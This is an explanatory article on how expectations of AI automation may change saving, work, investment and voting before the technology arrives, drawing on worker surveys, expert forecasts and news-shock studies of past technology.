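# How Expectations of AI Automation Change Work, Saving and Politics Before the Technology Arrives

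## How a belief about the future can change behavior now

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over much of the paid work in an economy can change how they save, study, work and vote years before that happens. Economists call this an anticipation effect, which is a change in behavior caused by a belief about a future event, whether or not the event happens. William Beveridge in 1909 and Arthur Pigou in 1927 already treated news about the future as a possible cause of booms and slumps. Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most of today's paid work and has large effects on economic growth, raise the same question on a larger scale.

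Suppose a 30-year-old translator earns $50,000 a year and plans to work until 65. She comes to believe that AI will do most translation within ten years, and that the remaining work will then pay her $30,000 a year. Her job hasn't changed yet, but she might start saving more, take a course in another field, or accept every assignment she can get before rates fall. She might ask for more pay now to make up for a career she expects to be short, or avoid asking for fear that her agency would turn to AI instead. She might also change her vote, for example to a party that promises income support for displaced workers.

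A translator may retrain because of a forecast that AI will cut her pay. Another, whose agency has already installed the software and cut her pay to $30,000, may well retrain too, and from outside the two decisions look the same. But if the forecast turns out wrong, the first translator has retrained for nothing. A more reassuring forecast next year could also change her mind, but it would not restore the second translator's pay.

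### The plan and the event

A belief about a future event can change behavior now, although the event itself can't, because causes come before their effects. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) applies this distinction to a method that measures a policy's effect by comparing the change over time in places that adopt it with the change in places that don't. Researchers who use the method usually assume "no anticipation", which they write as the claim that a later policy does not alter earlier outcomes. That claim is trivially true, but their practical concern is that people learn of the plan and act on it. Pennsylvania's insurers, for example, appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people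 on low incomes.

Piccininni and colleagues therefore give the plan its own symbol, P, separate from the policy itself. With Y₁ for the outcome before the policy starts, the anticipation effect is the average of

Y₁(if P = 1) − Y₁(if P = 0)

among those for whom the plan in fact exists. For the translator, P is her belief about AI and Y₁ is what she saves this year. The arrival of AI does not appear in the expression at all, which is why the effect can be real even if the event never comes. One thing is harder with AI than with Medicaid. An application to the federal government has a date and a text that everyone can read, whereas beliefs about AI differ from person to person and shift with each new model.

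Macroeconomists study such beliefs through news shocks, which Jaimovich and Rebelo (2009), in *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?*, define as information that helps predict future fundamentals, such as productivity, without changing current ones. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, model productivity gains from AI and find that foresight can change whether inflation rises or falls at first. If nobody expects the gains, inflation falls at first because firms can produce more before households start to spend more. If everybody expects them, households spend ahead of the gains and inflation rises at once.

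### Wealth, timing and caution

A belief about future income can affect, through three channels, how much people save and how many hours they work. The translator's numbers illustrate them, with interest, taxes and retirement left out to keep the arithmetic simple.

The wealth effect is the tendency to consume more and work less now because one expects to be richer later, or the reverse. The translator used to expect 35 years at $50,000. She now expects 10 years at $50,000 and 25 at $30,000, a total of $1.25 million, or about $35,700 a year. If she wants a steady standard of living, she has to cut her spending by about $14,300 a year starting now, a decade before her pay falls. In theory she should also want to work more, but it is doubtful how much more. Jaimovich and Rebelo point to a study of lottery winners in which prizes of $15,000 a year for 20 years had no effect on how much the winners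 worked.

Intertemporal substitution means moving work or spending between periods because wages or interest rates differ between them. If a worker earns $25 an hour in her thirties and expects to earn $15 in her forties, she gains $10 for each hour of work she moves from her forties to her thirties. Interest rates similarly affect when people spend, and the Euler equation makes this exact by relating interest rates to expected consumption growth.

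Precautionary saving is extra saving against an uncertain loss of income. Suppose the translator thinks she is equally likely to keep earning $50,000 or drop to $10,000. Her average expected income is still $30,000. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person has to spend. Under that assumption, a saved dollar is worth 80% more to her than if she were certain to earn $30,000, because the average of 1/50,000 and 1/10,000 is 1.8 times 1/30,000.

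The effects so far all push the translator toward saving and working more now, but only because she expects AI to leave her worse off in every respect. Suppose she instead believes that AI will make the country rich, and that wages and public transfers together will bring her either $100,000 or $20,000, with even odds. The average is $60,000, more than the $50,000 she earns today, so the wealth effect gives her a reason to spend some of it now. But the average of 1/100,000 and 1/20,000 is 1.5 times 1/50,000, so a dollar kept for later is worth 50% more to her than a dollar spent today. She therefore saves, whereas she would spend some of the gain now if she were certain of getting $60,000.

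Good news about future productivity can also raise or lower hours worked. It makes people feel richer and less inclined to work, but a higher return on savings gives them a reason to work more now and save the extra income. In many standard models the first effect, called the wealth effect, is stronger, so people work less, output falls, and the good news causes a recession. Jaimovich and Rebelo's model produces a boom only because it weakens the wealth effect on hours, lets firms run their equipment harder, and makes it costly to change investment quickly.

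In the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), people who worried about losing their job to AI expected to save less, although the researchers had thought they might save more as a precaution. This is a correlation, and people who are already short of money may worry more.

### Owners and wage earners

In Jaimovich and Rebelo's model economy, everyone is identical, so news of higher productivity is good for everyone. News about automation may not be, because automation changes how income is divided as well as how much of it there is. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays its workers 60. Its labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is 60%. If AI raises output to 130 and the labor share falls to 40%, total income rises by 30%, but wages fall from 60 to 52 and owners' income nearly doubles, from 40 to 78.

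*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) starts from the premise that when AI takes over the work of a truck driver or a lawyer, the wages go to whoever controls the AI system. People who foresee this have a reason to build up capital beforehand. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, models capital owners and workers as separate households. In its transformative scenario, growth keeps accelerating while the labor share falls toward zero. In another scenario, growth picks up but later sinks below its old trend because displaced workers spend less. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) likewise concludes that a productivity forecast alone cannot determine what happens to saving and consumption, which also depend on who owns the gains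 and whose wages suffer.

Most people with any savings depend on both wages and investments. The translator expects to lose 25 × $20,000 = $500,000 in wages. If she holds $100,000 in shares that she expects to quadruple, she gains $300,000 and is still worse off. A colleague who expects the same wage loss but holds $200,000 in the same shares gains $600,000 and comes out ahead. Even if they agree on every detail of the forecast, the translator should spend less now and her colleague can spend more. People may also expect automation to happen mostly to others. In the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, about 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected layoffs or falling employment in their industry.

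This makes national spending totals hard to interpret. The BIS says rising share prices, driven partly by AI optimism, have supported household spending. Worried wage earners could be cutting back at the same time, and the total would not show it.

### Expected effects and present ones

By December 2026, AI already does much software and office work. A student who avoids computer science may be worried about the job market of 2035, or she may be responding to the current one.

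Even translation is no longer a clear example of people acting on expectations alone. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a feature on a Chinese business news site, follows four translators. The going rate for written work has dropped from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less, and clients want only veterans, which leaves beginners almost no way in. One of the four now specializes in medical interpreting, another moved to a compliance job in the drug industry, and the others translate or interpret on the side. The imaginary translator faces much the same choices, but these four are responding to pay and orders that have already fallen, partly because of the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员"饭碗"？*, a report for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes the dean of a Beijing translation school as saying that firms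 deliver nearly 30% of translation jobs entirely by machine, and about 40% by machine with a human editing the result.

There is causal evidence that AI already affects the hiring of programmers. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 firms, which together employ 38% of US programmers, as they adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Early adopters were hiring faster than other firms even before Copilot came out, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which firms review their contracts with GitHub. Firms had set these dates before Copilot existed, and it was easier to buy during a review. After a year, adoption had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% among the firms whose reviews led them to adopt. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, with no rise in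 departures.

A graduate who finds fewer openings is therefore responding, at least partly, to something real. But technical hiring also shrank at firms that never adopted Copilot, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop since 2022 to wider contractions in these occupations. The 29% may also include the effect of expectations, since a firm that buys Copilot may hold off on hiring juniors partly because it expects next year's version to do more. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 31.3% of firms expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring and 5.5% expected an increase, though "no effect" was the most common answer.

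Three tests can help to separate belief from present conditions.

One test for anticipation is whether behavior changed before anyone adopted the technology. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) cites a case in which the supply of physicians responded to expected reforms of liability law before the reforms took effect. For AI, the period in which this test is useful is short and mostly over. In Denmark, according to research that *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes, chatbots had changed wages and hours by less than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. A change in Danish workers' plans during those two years would be stronger evidence of anticipation than the same change in 2026. However, a trend that began earlier can be mistaken for anticipation. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, finds that white-collar occupations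 heavy in first-pass work, such as drafting and data entry, grew more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. Researchers usually correct for anticipation by dropping the data from just before a policy starts. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) points out that this method assumes anticipation happens within a fixed period. The method doesn't suit a belief about 2035, because there is no fixed period in which people would act on it.

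An information experiment can test the effect of a belief without data from an earlier period. Researchers give randomly chosen survey respondents a fact or forecast and measure how it changes their beliefs and choices. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, told some full-time employees in the US and Japan that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47%. Both groups lived in the same labor market and had the same tools at work, so a systematic difference between them has to come from the number they saw. Respondents in both countries revised their beliefs. In Japan, those who came to expect more replacement also became keener to use AI at work. In the US they did not, though they did expect weaker demand for labor in the short term. The study recorded only questionnaire answers, not whether respondents retrained or opened a savings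 account. Respondents may also have inferred from the number that AI is already better than they had thought.

The horizon test works because a distant loss matters more to some people than to others. An installed system can lower pay for everybody in the trade this year. A system forecast for ten years from now would mean 25 years at lower pay for the translator, but no loss for a colleague of 58 who will retire in seven years. If the young respond and those near retirement don't, expectation is a likely cause. Age alone can mislead, though, because AI already in use also hurts juniors most, as it did at Raymond and Dillon's firms. Comparing people of the same age who give different dates for AI's arrival is safer.

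Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation*, surveyed Japanese workers in the winter of 2025–26. They found that anxiety about replacement made younger and older workers more inclined to quit and middle-aged workers less inclined, a pattern that remaining working years alone do not predict. To isolate anxiety, they used AI exposure, a researcher's estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. AI is often already used in highly exposed jobs, so some of what they measured may be the effect of its current use. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, subtracts the share of tasks that AI does now from the share it could do, and uses the gap to gauge how uncertain each career is. Comparing occupations with the same current use but different gaps would come closer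 to isolating the effect of expectations about the future, provided that workers' beliefs follow the gap.

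## What workers, students and experts expect from AI

Estimates of how many people expect to lose their job to AI vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions. For the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anat Bracha, Rees Hagler and Jenny Tang asked US workers how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they worried about losing their job to AI, and counted a 4 or 5 as worry. They asked this in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, a monthly internet survey of about 1,300 household heads. The worried share rose from 5% in December 2024 to just over 10% in December 2025. The statement gives no date, so someone who expects to lose their job next spring can give the same answer as someone who expects to lose it in 2040.

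Worry was most common in consumer services (23%) and leisure services (21%), and rare in education (2%). It rose among nearly all groups. Among people with doctorates, it rose from 0% in 2024 to 14% a year later, though a survey of this size includes few of them. More than half of leisure workers expected AI to create new positions in their industry.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they thought they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. This is a measure of perceived automation risk, the probability a person gives to losing their job, or not finding one, because of machines or AI. They surveyed about 25,100 workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, but asked everyone this question only in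 the last wave. Before that, they asked only people who already used AI at work.

The 20% average can be far from the typical worker's estimate. Among people who don't use AI at work, the average was 18%, but 53% put the risk below 5%, so the other 47% must have put it at about a third on average. Estimates over different periods are also hard to compare. A constant 20% risk every two years adds up to 67% over ten years, yet the workers whom Golin and Rauh surveyed put their ten-year risk at 35%. The surveys differ in other ways, but people may also be bad at scaling a risk up to a longer period.

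### Fears and layoffs so far

Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with what had happened to jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, checking whether job postings fell and layoffs rose in occupations where language models can speed up more of the work. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of an occupation's workers they predicted would use AI, postings were 2.7% lower and the monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment was 0.14 percentage points higher. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a fall in postings of more than about 8% is unlikely. Using an exposure score from Anthropic, the AI company, they found an 11% fall in postings. They distrust that result because the score relies on actual use of AI, and firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted AI sooner.

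Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". That is premature for the fears of March 2026, because the two years they cover end in March 2028 and the job postings data stop in February 2025. The researchers themselves leave open whether workers are correctly forecasting layoffs that haven't happened yet.

Their results also fit the fall in junior hiring that Raymond and Dillon found at firms that adopted Copilot, because departures did not rise at those firms. So far AI may have done more harm to people looking for a first job than to people who already have one. Both survey questions are therefore a poor guide to students' expectations, since students have no job to lose. General opinion surveys are even vaguer. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, without mentioning work or a date.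 In response, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

### Worry for others and worry for oneself

In the Boston Fed survey, 60% of workers expected AI to eliminate jobs in their industry, while about 10% feared for their own. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the shares were 65% and 3%. Wishful thinking may explain the gap, but the two expectations can also be consistent. If an industry of 1,000 people is going to dismiss 50 of them, all 1,000 can correctly expect layoffs while each faces a risk of only 5%.

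*Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026) makes the same point formally. Nobody can observe a worker's true risk, so researchers can't tell from the size of the gap whether she is biased. They can observe how the gap changes when people use AI a lot, and the possible explanations predict different changes. If personal risk is hard to picture, using AI should make it easier to picture and narrow the gap. If people want to be reassured, users will focus on the tool's mistakes and the gap should widen. If people tend to think themselves safer than others, using AI should make no difference.

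Ford tested this with a Pew survey that asked 5,145 employed adults whether AI would have a major impact over the next 20 years on workers generally and on themselves. About 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% on themselves. Among light users of AI, those who expected a major impact on workers were 40 percentage points more likely than the rest to expect one on themselves too. Among heavy users, who used AI at least several times a day, the difference was 50 points, so the two expectations were more closely linked. Ford treats the answers as concern, although a "major impact" can be a good one. Pew also ran the survey in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, when heavy use meant something quite different from what it means in late 2026.

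More recent evidence also links AI use to fear of losing one's job. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, people who used AI at work put their risk of losing their job to it at 25%, against 18% for those who didn't. Among users in the same broad occupation, each extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. Nearly half of the less fearful users used AI for writing, compared with a third of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics. People may be more inclined to conclude that AI can do their job when it writes their code than when it drafts their emails, which they may see only as saving time.

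In the Boston Fed survey, however, only 6% of workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive worried about their jobs, about the same share as among those who strongly disagreed. Worry was highest, at 21%, among workers who neither agreed nor disagreed. Many of them also reported new and unmanageable demands at work, and Bracha, Hagler and Tang suspect that they were using AI without getting much out of it and felt they were falling behind. None of these surveys shows that using AI makes workers afraid, because workers who already feel insecure may turn to AI to keep up.

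### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast the US economy under each. AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

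| AI in 2030 | Example of what it can do | Probability, economists | Probability, public | Yearly growth 2025–29, economists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 40.8% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 41.0% | 2.6% |
| Rapid progress | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 14.0% | 18.1% | 3.3% |

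The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2.5%, somewhat above most official forecasts. So an economist with these views would raise her growth forecast by less than one percentage point if she became certain of rapid progress. The most common reason economists gave for expecting such a small effect was slow adoption. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and AI also needs power plants and chips.

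Under rapid AI progress, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6% in early 2025. Under slow progress the forecast was 59.2%. Karger and colleagues applied the 4.2-point difference to about 270 million people to estimate that AI would eliminate roughly 10 million jobs. Rapid progress would also lower the labor share from about 55% to 45%, yet the median household's income would be about $100,000, compared with $93,000 without rapid progress. The economists expected little change for young people by 2030, with unemployment among 20-to-24-year-olds at 11% under rapid progress and 9.5% in their overall forecast.

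Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, the total spread in the forecasts is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the spread that remains once the scenario is known, and the second is the spread caused by not knowing the scenario. Both can be split into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists. For growth by 2030, individual uncertainty makes up more than 80% of the total spread. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounts for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for only 0.3%.

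The calculation can misclassify disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, because two economists may imagine quite different AI under the label "rapid". Karger and colleagues also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides some disagreement about pace, though probably not much, since the growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. Selection is a bigger worry, because only 147 of the 4,866 experts they invited finished. But they report that a similar panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability and still made nearly the same economic forecasts, as one would expect if pace matters little to the forecasts.

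The public forecast 2.4% growth for 2030, almost the same as economists did, but the two groups preferred different policies. Among the public, 57.1% supported a federal job guarantee at $15 an hour or more, compared with 13.7% of economists. Support for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month was 47.9% among the public and 37.4% among economists. Economists preferred retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers, which 71.8% of them supported and the public also liked. They opposed the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise labor force participation more than any other policy on the list. Differences in forecasts therefore explain little of the disagreement, which probably has more to do with views about what the government should do.

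### AI company staff and the record of past forecasts

People who build AI expect far more from it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic of its own staff and of US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The summary also reports that, on average, employed adults expected AI to be able to do the work in 28% of their working hours by 2030, compared with 75% for staff.

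Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore argue that the groups share roughly the same picture of the labor market and disagree about AI. This is compatible with the findings of Karger and colleagues, because economists can agree about AI's pace and disagree about its effects even if engineers and the public disagree about AI itself.

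Growth forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers fed each person's answers about tasks and time saved into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030 and the median staff member's 17.1%. Karger and colleagues asked the public directly and got 2.4%. Few people would work out the growth rate implied by their beliefs about their own tasks, and fewer would plan their savings around it. Economists expected only 3.3% even when told to assume AI that outperforms people at most tasks, which means much of the gap between their forecast and 17.1% comes from disagreement about economics.

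Staff at an AI company may be better informed about what is coming, or more inclined to believe in their product. Past forecasts are some evidence for the first explanation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their "in six months" was about right when read as six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which many readers had dismissed as hype, also underestimated progress.

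This is a reason to think that the 12.6% chance superforecasters gave to rapid progress by 2030 is too low. It is much weaker evidence about jobs, because people can underestimate how fast AI improves and still overestimate how soon firms will dismiss workers. Hartley and colleagues' results up to 2025 suggest that some workers expected dismissals too soon.

### Who has reason to act

The translator from the earlier example stood to lose $500,000 in wages over her career. If she thinks the chance of that is 2%, her expected loss is $10,000, and a $15,000 course that would protect her pay isn't worth taking. If she thinks it is 50%, her expected loss is $250,000 and the course is well worth taking. Most workers are nearer to the first case. But 10% of those who use AI at work think they have a more than 50% chance of losing their job to it within two years, which gives them a strong reason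 to save or retrain whether or not they are right.

Anthropic's staff hold the strongest beliefs of any group here, but they could expect AI to be able to do their work without expecting to lose their income, especially if they own shares in the company. Economists' overall forecasts put unemployment at 5% in 2030, which gives them little reason to change their own plans. Much of the public expects AI to harm mainly other people's jobs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 64% of Americans think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. People who expect fewer jobs but don't fear for their own have little reason to save more or retrain, but they may still vote for a party that promises a job guarantee.

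## What past news about technology did to spending, hours and investment

Surveys about AI go back only a few years, but economists have used US data from about 1960 onward to estimate how households and firms respond to news about promising technology before it raises productivity. Most measure total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not account for. They agree that people consume more after good news, but disagree about whether people also work more and firms invest more.

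### Why good news should cause a slump

In the textbook growth model, the wealth effect of good news reduces both output and investment today. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which households consume 80 and firms invest 20. People then learn that productivity will rise in three years. Today's machines and methods haven't changed, so output can change only if people work more or less. If they work 1% less, output falls to about 99.4, using the weight that Jaimovich and Rebelo give to labor in production. If they also consume 1% more, consumption rises to 80.8 and investment falls 7%, to about 18.6.

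Consumption, hours and investment usually rise together in booms, a pattern economists call comovement. Barro and King pointed out in 1984 that the standard model has trouble producing this pattern from news about future technology, as Barsky and Sims note in *News Shocks and Business Cycles* (2011). So either such news doesn't cause booms, or the model is incomplete.

### Finding news in the data

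Researchers have no direct record of what people believed about technology in, say, 1975. Instead, they use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts each variable, such as consumption, hours or share prices, from recent values of all of them. They then try to work out how much of the gap between each forecast and the actual outcome came from news about technology.

Beaudry and Portier (2004), in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations*, studied share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect. They isolated a shock that moves share prices but raises productivity only after a long delay. They interpret it as news about future technology, because an ordinary technology shock would raise productivity immediately and a change in monetary policy would not raise it years later. They estimate that the shock explains about 50% of business-cycle fluctuations.

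Barsky and Sims started from productivity instead. They assume that only two kinds of shock move it, a surprise that changes it immediately and news that changes it later. After removing the surprises, they look for the shock that best explains productivity over the next ten years. If Ω(h) is the share of the error in forecasting productivity h quarters ahead that news accounts for, they choose the news shock that maximizes

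Ω(0) + Ω(1) + … + Ω(40)

on the condition that news has no effect on productivity in the quarter it arrives. They tried this on 2,000 artificial datasets from a model in which they knew the true news, and the median correlation between the true shock and their estimate was 0.81.

Patents are a more direct record of new technology, and a patent can come years before the products that use it. Kodak received a patent on an electronic still camera in December 1978 but did not sell a digital single-lens reflex camera until 1991. *Patent-Based News Shocks* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić, 2019) uses an index that values each patent by how much the owner's share price moved in the days around the grant. The index covers patents of listed US firms from 1961 to 2010.

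The table gives the responses at the time the news arrives.

| Study | When productivity rises | Consumption | Hours | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaudry and Portier | After three to four years | Up | Up | Up |
| Barsky and Sims | Soon, peaking after about five years | Up 0.2% | Down | Down |
| Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić | After about five quarters | Up 0.1% | Up | Up 0.25% |

Barsky and Sims found the slump that the textbook model predicts. Real wages also rose, as expected if people want to work less. In four of the six US recessions between 1961 and 2007, the news shocks they identified would by themselves have raised output. Barsky, Basu and Lee (2014) also found that investment and hours typically fall at first, but whether activity later rises ahead of productivity depended on how they set up the equations.

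The conflict is largely about when productivity should start to rise. Barsky and Sims object that Beaudry and Portier's news shock takes years to affect productivity. They also object that it leaves about a third of the error in productivity forecasts unexplained over a business cycle, compared with less than 5% for their own shock, so some other cause may be affecting those data. Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić object that productivity rises so quickly in Barsky and Sims's results that the economy may be responding to the gains themselves rather than to news of them. They add that small revisions to the official productivity series can change the estimated effects of news.

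Patents provide the stronger evidence of an anticipation effect. Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić estimate that output rose by 0.15% immediately, more than a year before any clear rise in productivity. However, their patent index uses share prices and was high during the dot-com bubble, so it may partly measure investors' enthusiasm. In *Patents, News, and Business Cycles*, Miranda-Agrippino, Hacioglu-Hoke and Bluwstein used patent applications without share prices and also found that output, consumption and investment rose well before productivity.

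Even so, Miranda-Agrippino and colleagues find that news explains a modest share of the business cycle, much less than in Beaudry and Portier's data. An earlier draft, Miranda-Agrippino and Hacioglu Hoke's *When creativity strikes*, put the share at about a tenth. Another version of *Patents, News, and Business Cycles* reports that share prices reacted immediately, while consumers took longer to raise their expectations because the labor market was weak. If the same is true of AI, households may hold back on spending until they see better jobs, even as investors bid up shares.

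### How to get a boom from news

Jaimovich and Rebelo's three changes to the textbook model work only in combination. They start by weakening the wealth effect on hours. In their model a person's well-being depends on

C − ψNᶿX, where X = Cᵞ × (last period's X)¹⁻ᵞ

C is consumption, N is hours worked, and ψ and θ set how unpleasant work is. X makes work more unpleasant as people get richer, and γ controls how fast this happens. If γ is 1, X equals current consumption, and people who feel richer cut their hours at once. If γ is 0, X never changes and wealth has no effect on hours. The model produces a boom from news about productivity when γ is below 0.65, and Jaimovich and Rebelo set it to 0.001. The study in which lottery winners did not cut their hours supports a low γ.

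A low γ keeps hours from falling, but people still have no reason to work more, because an extra hour of work produces no more than before until the new technology arrives. In the example, output stays at 100 and consumption rises to 80.8, so investment still falls to 19.2.

Jaimovich and Rebelo's model therefore lets firms run their machines harder, which makes each hour of work more productive and gives people a reason to work longer. Real firms seem to do this. Barsky and Sims use a productivity series that corrects for how hard firms work their equipment and staff. Without the correction, measured productivity is about a third more volatile, and its correlation with output is about 0.8 instead of 0.4.

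Running machines harder wears them out, so a firm needs a reason to do so before the technology arrives. In the model, the reason is that changing investment quickly is costly. A firm that expects to invest heavily in two years starts now to spread out the change. Higher investment this year also makes next year's investment cheaper, so worn-out machines cost less to replace. The evidence for these adjustment costs is indirect. Jaimovich and Rebelo cite research by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans, who found that costs of this form match investment's response to monetary policy better than older versions do.

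Jaimovich and Rebelo acknowledge that the literature gives little guidance on the size of these costs, or on how much faster machines wear out when firms run them harder. Their model produces an economy-wide boom across a wide range of values. But for makers of consumer goods and makers of capital goods to both expand, as they do in real booms, γ has to be below about 0.006, which means almost no short-run wealth effect. That is a much stronger assumption than the economy-wide boom requires.

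The effect of news also depends on its type. In the model, news that productivity will rise has a smaller effect than the rise itself, but news of better capital goods causes most of its increase in output as soon as people hear it. Ben Zeev (2011), in *News Shocks about Future Investment Specific Technology and Business Cycles*, found that such news raised consumption, hours and investment in the US and explained 70% of their variation over the business cycle. That share is far higher than the patent studies attribute to news, and is probably too high. The finding is still relevant to AI, because forecasts of better AI are also forecasts of better chips and software.

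Jaimovich and Rebelo interpret the late 1990s as a period when firms invested because of what they expected from new technology, then cut back when it disappointed them. Some models of AI investment produce the same sequence. After 1995, analysts' forecasts of long-run earnings growth for large US companies rose from about 11.5% a year to 17.7% in 2001. From 1985 to 2004, these companies' investment had a correlation of 0.60 with forecast earnings growth and −0.21 with actual earnings. These correlations don't prove that expectations drove investment, since analysts may have raised their forecasts because they saw firms investing.

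### Does news of better technology raise prices?

Barsky and Sims found that inflation fell significantly after good news about technology, and Barsky, Basu and Lee found that it often stayed low for ten quarters or more. One explanation is that firms that change prices only occasionally set them with future costs in mind, and higher productivity will lower those costs. Aldasoro and colleagues' model of AI would suggest that inflation should have risen, because households in the model spend ahead of expected gains and so push up prices.

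Other studies found that inflation fell after news about technology, but Cascaldi-Garcia and Vukotić found a slight rise. They attribute the fall in other studies to errors in measured productivity, which their patent index avoids. The historical record therefore doesn't settle whether expected AI gains would raise prices before the gains arrive. Any rise would also depend on how many people expect the gains, and the public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected only modest growth.

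In May and June 2024, Aoki and colleagues tested whether beliefs about AI change expected inflation. They told workers that generative AI could replace either 14% or 47% of jobs, and asked the same questions before and after. In Japan, each additional percentage point of jobs that workers expected AI to replace within a year raised the inflation they expected over that year by 0.26 points. The effect on expected inflation five to ten years ahead was 0.10 to 0.17 points. The experiment found no significant effect in the US at any horizon.

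The Japanese result is uncertain, partly because the figures barely changed people's beliefs. Respondents whose ten-year forecast was ten points below the figure they were shown raised it by only about one point on average, and 59% didn't change their forecast at all. The estimate of 0.26 has a standard error of 0.14, so it is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Its size is also unclear, because Aoki and colleagues converted the answers, which ran from −5% to +5%, to a scale from 0 to 1. If the 0.26 refers to points on that scale, the effect on expected inflation is only about a tenth as large.

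Aoki and colleagues suggest that Japanese respondents expected firms to invest heavily in AI and so push up prices. But on average, respondents didn't expect significantly more investment. Only those in creative jobs, about a ninth of the Japanese sample, did.

The US averages combine responses that differed by education. Americans with a college degree who came to expect more job replacement also expected lower investment and much weaker demand for their own work over the next year. Those without a degree expected higher investment in the longer run, though this result is statistically weak. College graduates may have taken the forecast as a sign of a slump, while those without a degree took it as a sign of a boom. Because both groups were responding to a message about jobs, the experiment is a closer match for automation than the historical studies of productivity news.

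### When wages fall as output rises

Past technology news was mostly good for workers. After Barsky and Sims's news shocks, real wages eventually rose by about as much as output. News about earlier kinds of AI seems to have been good for workers too. In *AI News Shocks and the Macroeconomy*, Evgenidis and Fasianos (2025) trained software to pick out the AI patents among about 550,000 UK patent documents from 1982 to 2022. They removed the part of the filings that Bank of England forecasts could explain, because firms may file more patents when they expect the economy to do well. After an unexpected rise in AI patents, output, investment, wages and hours all rose and unemployment fell.

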